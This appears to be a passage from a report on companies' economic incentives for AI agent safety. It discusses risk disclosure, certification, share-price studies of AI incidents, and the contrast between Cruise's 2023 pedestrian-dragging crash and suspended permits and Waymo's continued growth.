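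Publicity can make companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports.

### Disclosure and certificates as signals

A careful company wants customers and investors to know that it is careful, but a careless one can make the same claims. A claim is informative only if it is harder for the careless company to make. A travel company can therefore give evidence that it is careful by publishing its error rate, checked by an outside auditor, but not by promising "responsible AI".

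Investors seem to reward some disclosures. Gordon, Loeb and Sohail compared 1,641 cases in which companies voluntarily disclosed information about their computer security with 19,266 in which they did not. According to Celeny and colleagues' summary of the study, companies that disclosed tended to be worth more, and disclosure can lower litigation costs and the cost of capital, the return that investors and lenders demand. For a company that raises $50 million, a cost of capital just 0.1 percentage points lower would save $50,000 a year, half of the travel company's private optimum. However, companies with good security have more to gain from disclosing it, so the security itself may explain part of the difference in value.

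Investors learn little about a company from a risk warning that most companies issue. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, studies had linked companies' warnings about cyber risk to later breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to issue such warnings regardless of their actual risk. Warnings about AI may be becoming less informative too. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of S&P 500 companies called AI a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. Reputational damage was the risk they cited most often, at 38%.

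Certificates could help customers who cannot test an agent themselves, and most agents on the market already have one in some form. But a certificate rewards firms only for the qualities it covers. For example, a travel company could be certified for data security and still book one in ten guests into the wrong hotel.

### Share prices and AI risk

There are few event studies of AI incidents, and the most striking result is one of the weakest. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average short-term fall of 21.04%, many times larger than in the breach studies, but its sample was five US financial companies. One company losing nearly all its value for another reason could produce that average even if the other four had barely moved. The result is therefore not a reliable guide to what an agent's failure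 would cost a deployer.

Allmendinger and colleagues report that another study, by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already allowed for it. The smaller reaction also gives companies a reason to disclose as many risks as possible.

*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines expected failures rather than actual ones by comparing companies outside the technology industry in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies with low ratings for managing environmental, social and governance risks did 4 percentage points worse than those with high ratings, after allowing for how much each stood to gain from AI. Ratings for privacy and data security mattered most, and the effect was stronger at companies more exposed to AI.

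Analysts did not lower their profit forecasts for the poorly rated companies, but options that pay out after a large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive, so investors seem to have become more worried about rare disasters. If so, poor risk management already makes it more expensive for these companies to raise money. However, the ratings may also reflect other weaknesses, and investors may fear lawsuits and fines as much as lost customers.

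### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless car failures are unusually visible and easy to trace, since people notice a crash and can see whose car it was. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

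On October 24, California suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers without a driver and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless rides across the country and later recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the recall, and similar corrections at other companies, to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

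Cruise is weak evidence that safety failures hurt a company through its reputation, because the victim was a bystander and California suspended Cruise's driverless rides on October 24, so passengers there could no longer choose them. The best evidence on reputation alone would be the number of rides in the three weeks between the crash and the suspension. The effects of reputation and the suspension also overlap. The state acted partly because it believed Cruise had not been honest with it, which suggests that a company's reputation with its regulator can matter more than its reputation with customers.

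Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, kept its permits and continued to carry passengers in the same city. By August 2024 it was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week. Waymo should have struggled to find passengers if the Cruise crash had destroyed trust in driverless cars generally. Other factors may also explain its growth, since it was expanding its service and had just lost a competitor. Still, the contrast suggests that losing its permit hurt Cruise more than passengers' fears did. A travel company needs no such permit to run a booking agent, so a bystander harmed by the agent cannot count on a regulator to suspend it within weeks.
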